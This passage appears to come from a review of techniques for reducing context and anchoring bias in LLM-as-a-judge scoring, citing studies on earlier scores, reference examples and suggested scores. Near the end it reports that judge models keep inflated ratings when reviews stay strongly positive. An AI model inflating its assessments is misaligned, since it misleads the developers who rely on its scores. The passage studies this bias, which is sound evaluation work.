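Starting a new conversation for each item completely removes the influence of earlier items, because it reproduces the no-context baseline. It doesn't correct a judge that was already too harsh or lenient. When the context may be informative, Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer without it first, then report whether the context changes the rating. The two ratings should come from separate calls, because the first could otherwise anchor the second.

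Balancing the verdicts in the examples kept the judge close to human consensus in the study by Ahmad and colleagues, but it didn't remove the common shift in Temkit's study. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend averaging over at least four sets of examples. They propose calibration as well, which estimates the judge's general preference for "Yes" or "No" and corrects the probabilities for it, but they have not yet tested this on their judge.

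#### Removing or disclaiming an earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt when the judge doesn't need them. They also tested a warning to ignore such information, with different results on two tasks. When GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages, a wrong class in the prompt lowered accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and 0.0 points with it. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −5.0 to +4.6, so the warning may not have removed the whole effect. When the model was asked to reason step by step, accuracy still fell by 5.5 points, which was not clearly different from the fall with neither instruction.

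On the summarization task, the warning didn't reduce the fall in scores after a low earlier score. It raised the average score in that condition from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the baseline by slightly more. Comparing the new average with the old baseline would make the warning seem to help, so a test of a remedy needs a separate baseline with the same added instructions but no context.

#### A scored reference example

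A developer can also show the judge another answer with its score, as a fixed point on the scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested this on RewardBench 2, a collection of questions with one good and three worse answers each. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a question counted as correct only if the good answer scored higher than all three others. As examples, the judge saw a good answer to another question in the same category, a bad one, one of each, or an answer from a different category.

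| Reference example | Accuracy with one call per answer | Accuracy with eight calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good, one bad | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Different category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The examples raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points with one call. With eight calls, the largest gain was 0.2 points, and the good example lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, although the paper's text describes all the results as within 0.2 points of the result without an example. The margins of error are about 2 points, so the ranking of the examples is uncertain. Adding a one-sentence criterion for each category raised accuracy more, by 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 points with eight.

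These figures don't show whether any example inflated or deflated the scores, because all four answers to a question shared the same example and accuracy depends only on which answer scored highest. The researcher could get H and L from the same calls by comparing the average score under each example with the average under no example. The researcher would also have to check each example's score, because an answer that is worse than its rivals may still score 7, which makes it a high context for a target that scores 5.

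#### A suggested score

Another approach gives the judge a suggested score for the target itself, so that its rating assimilates toward that score. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) tested this with a model that reviews research. The suggested scores corrected ratings that were too low more readily than ratings that were too high. When a low rating was corrected, the written review became more positive too. Ratings that were too high tended to persist when the review stayed strongly positive or left out weaknesses that human reviewers had used to justify a lower score. The paper suggests that this difference may arise because training encourages models to write positively. A developer who tested the method only on ratings that were too low would overestimate how well it corrects inflation.
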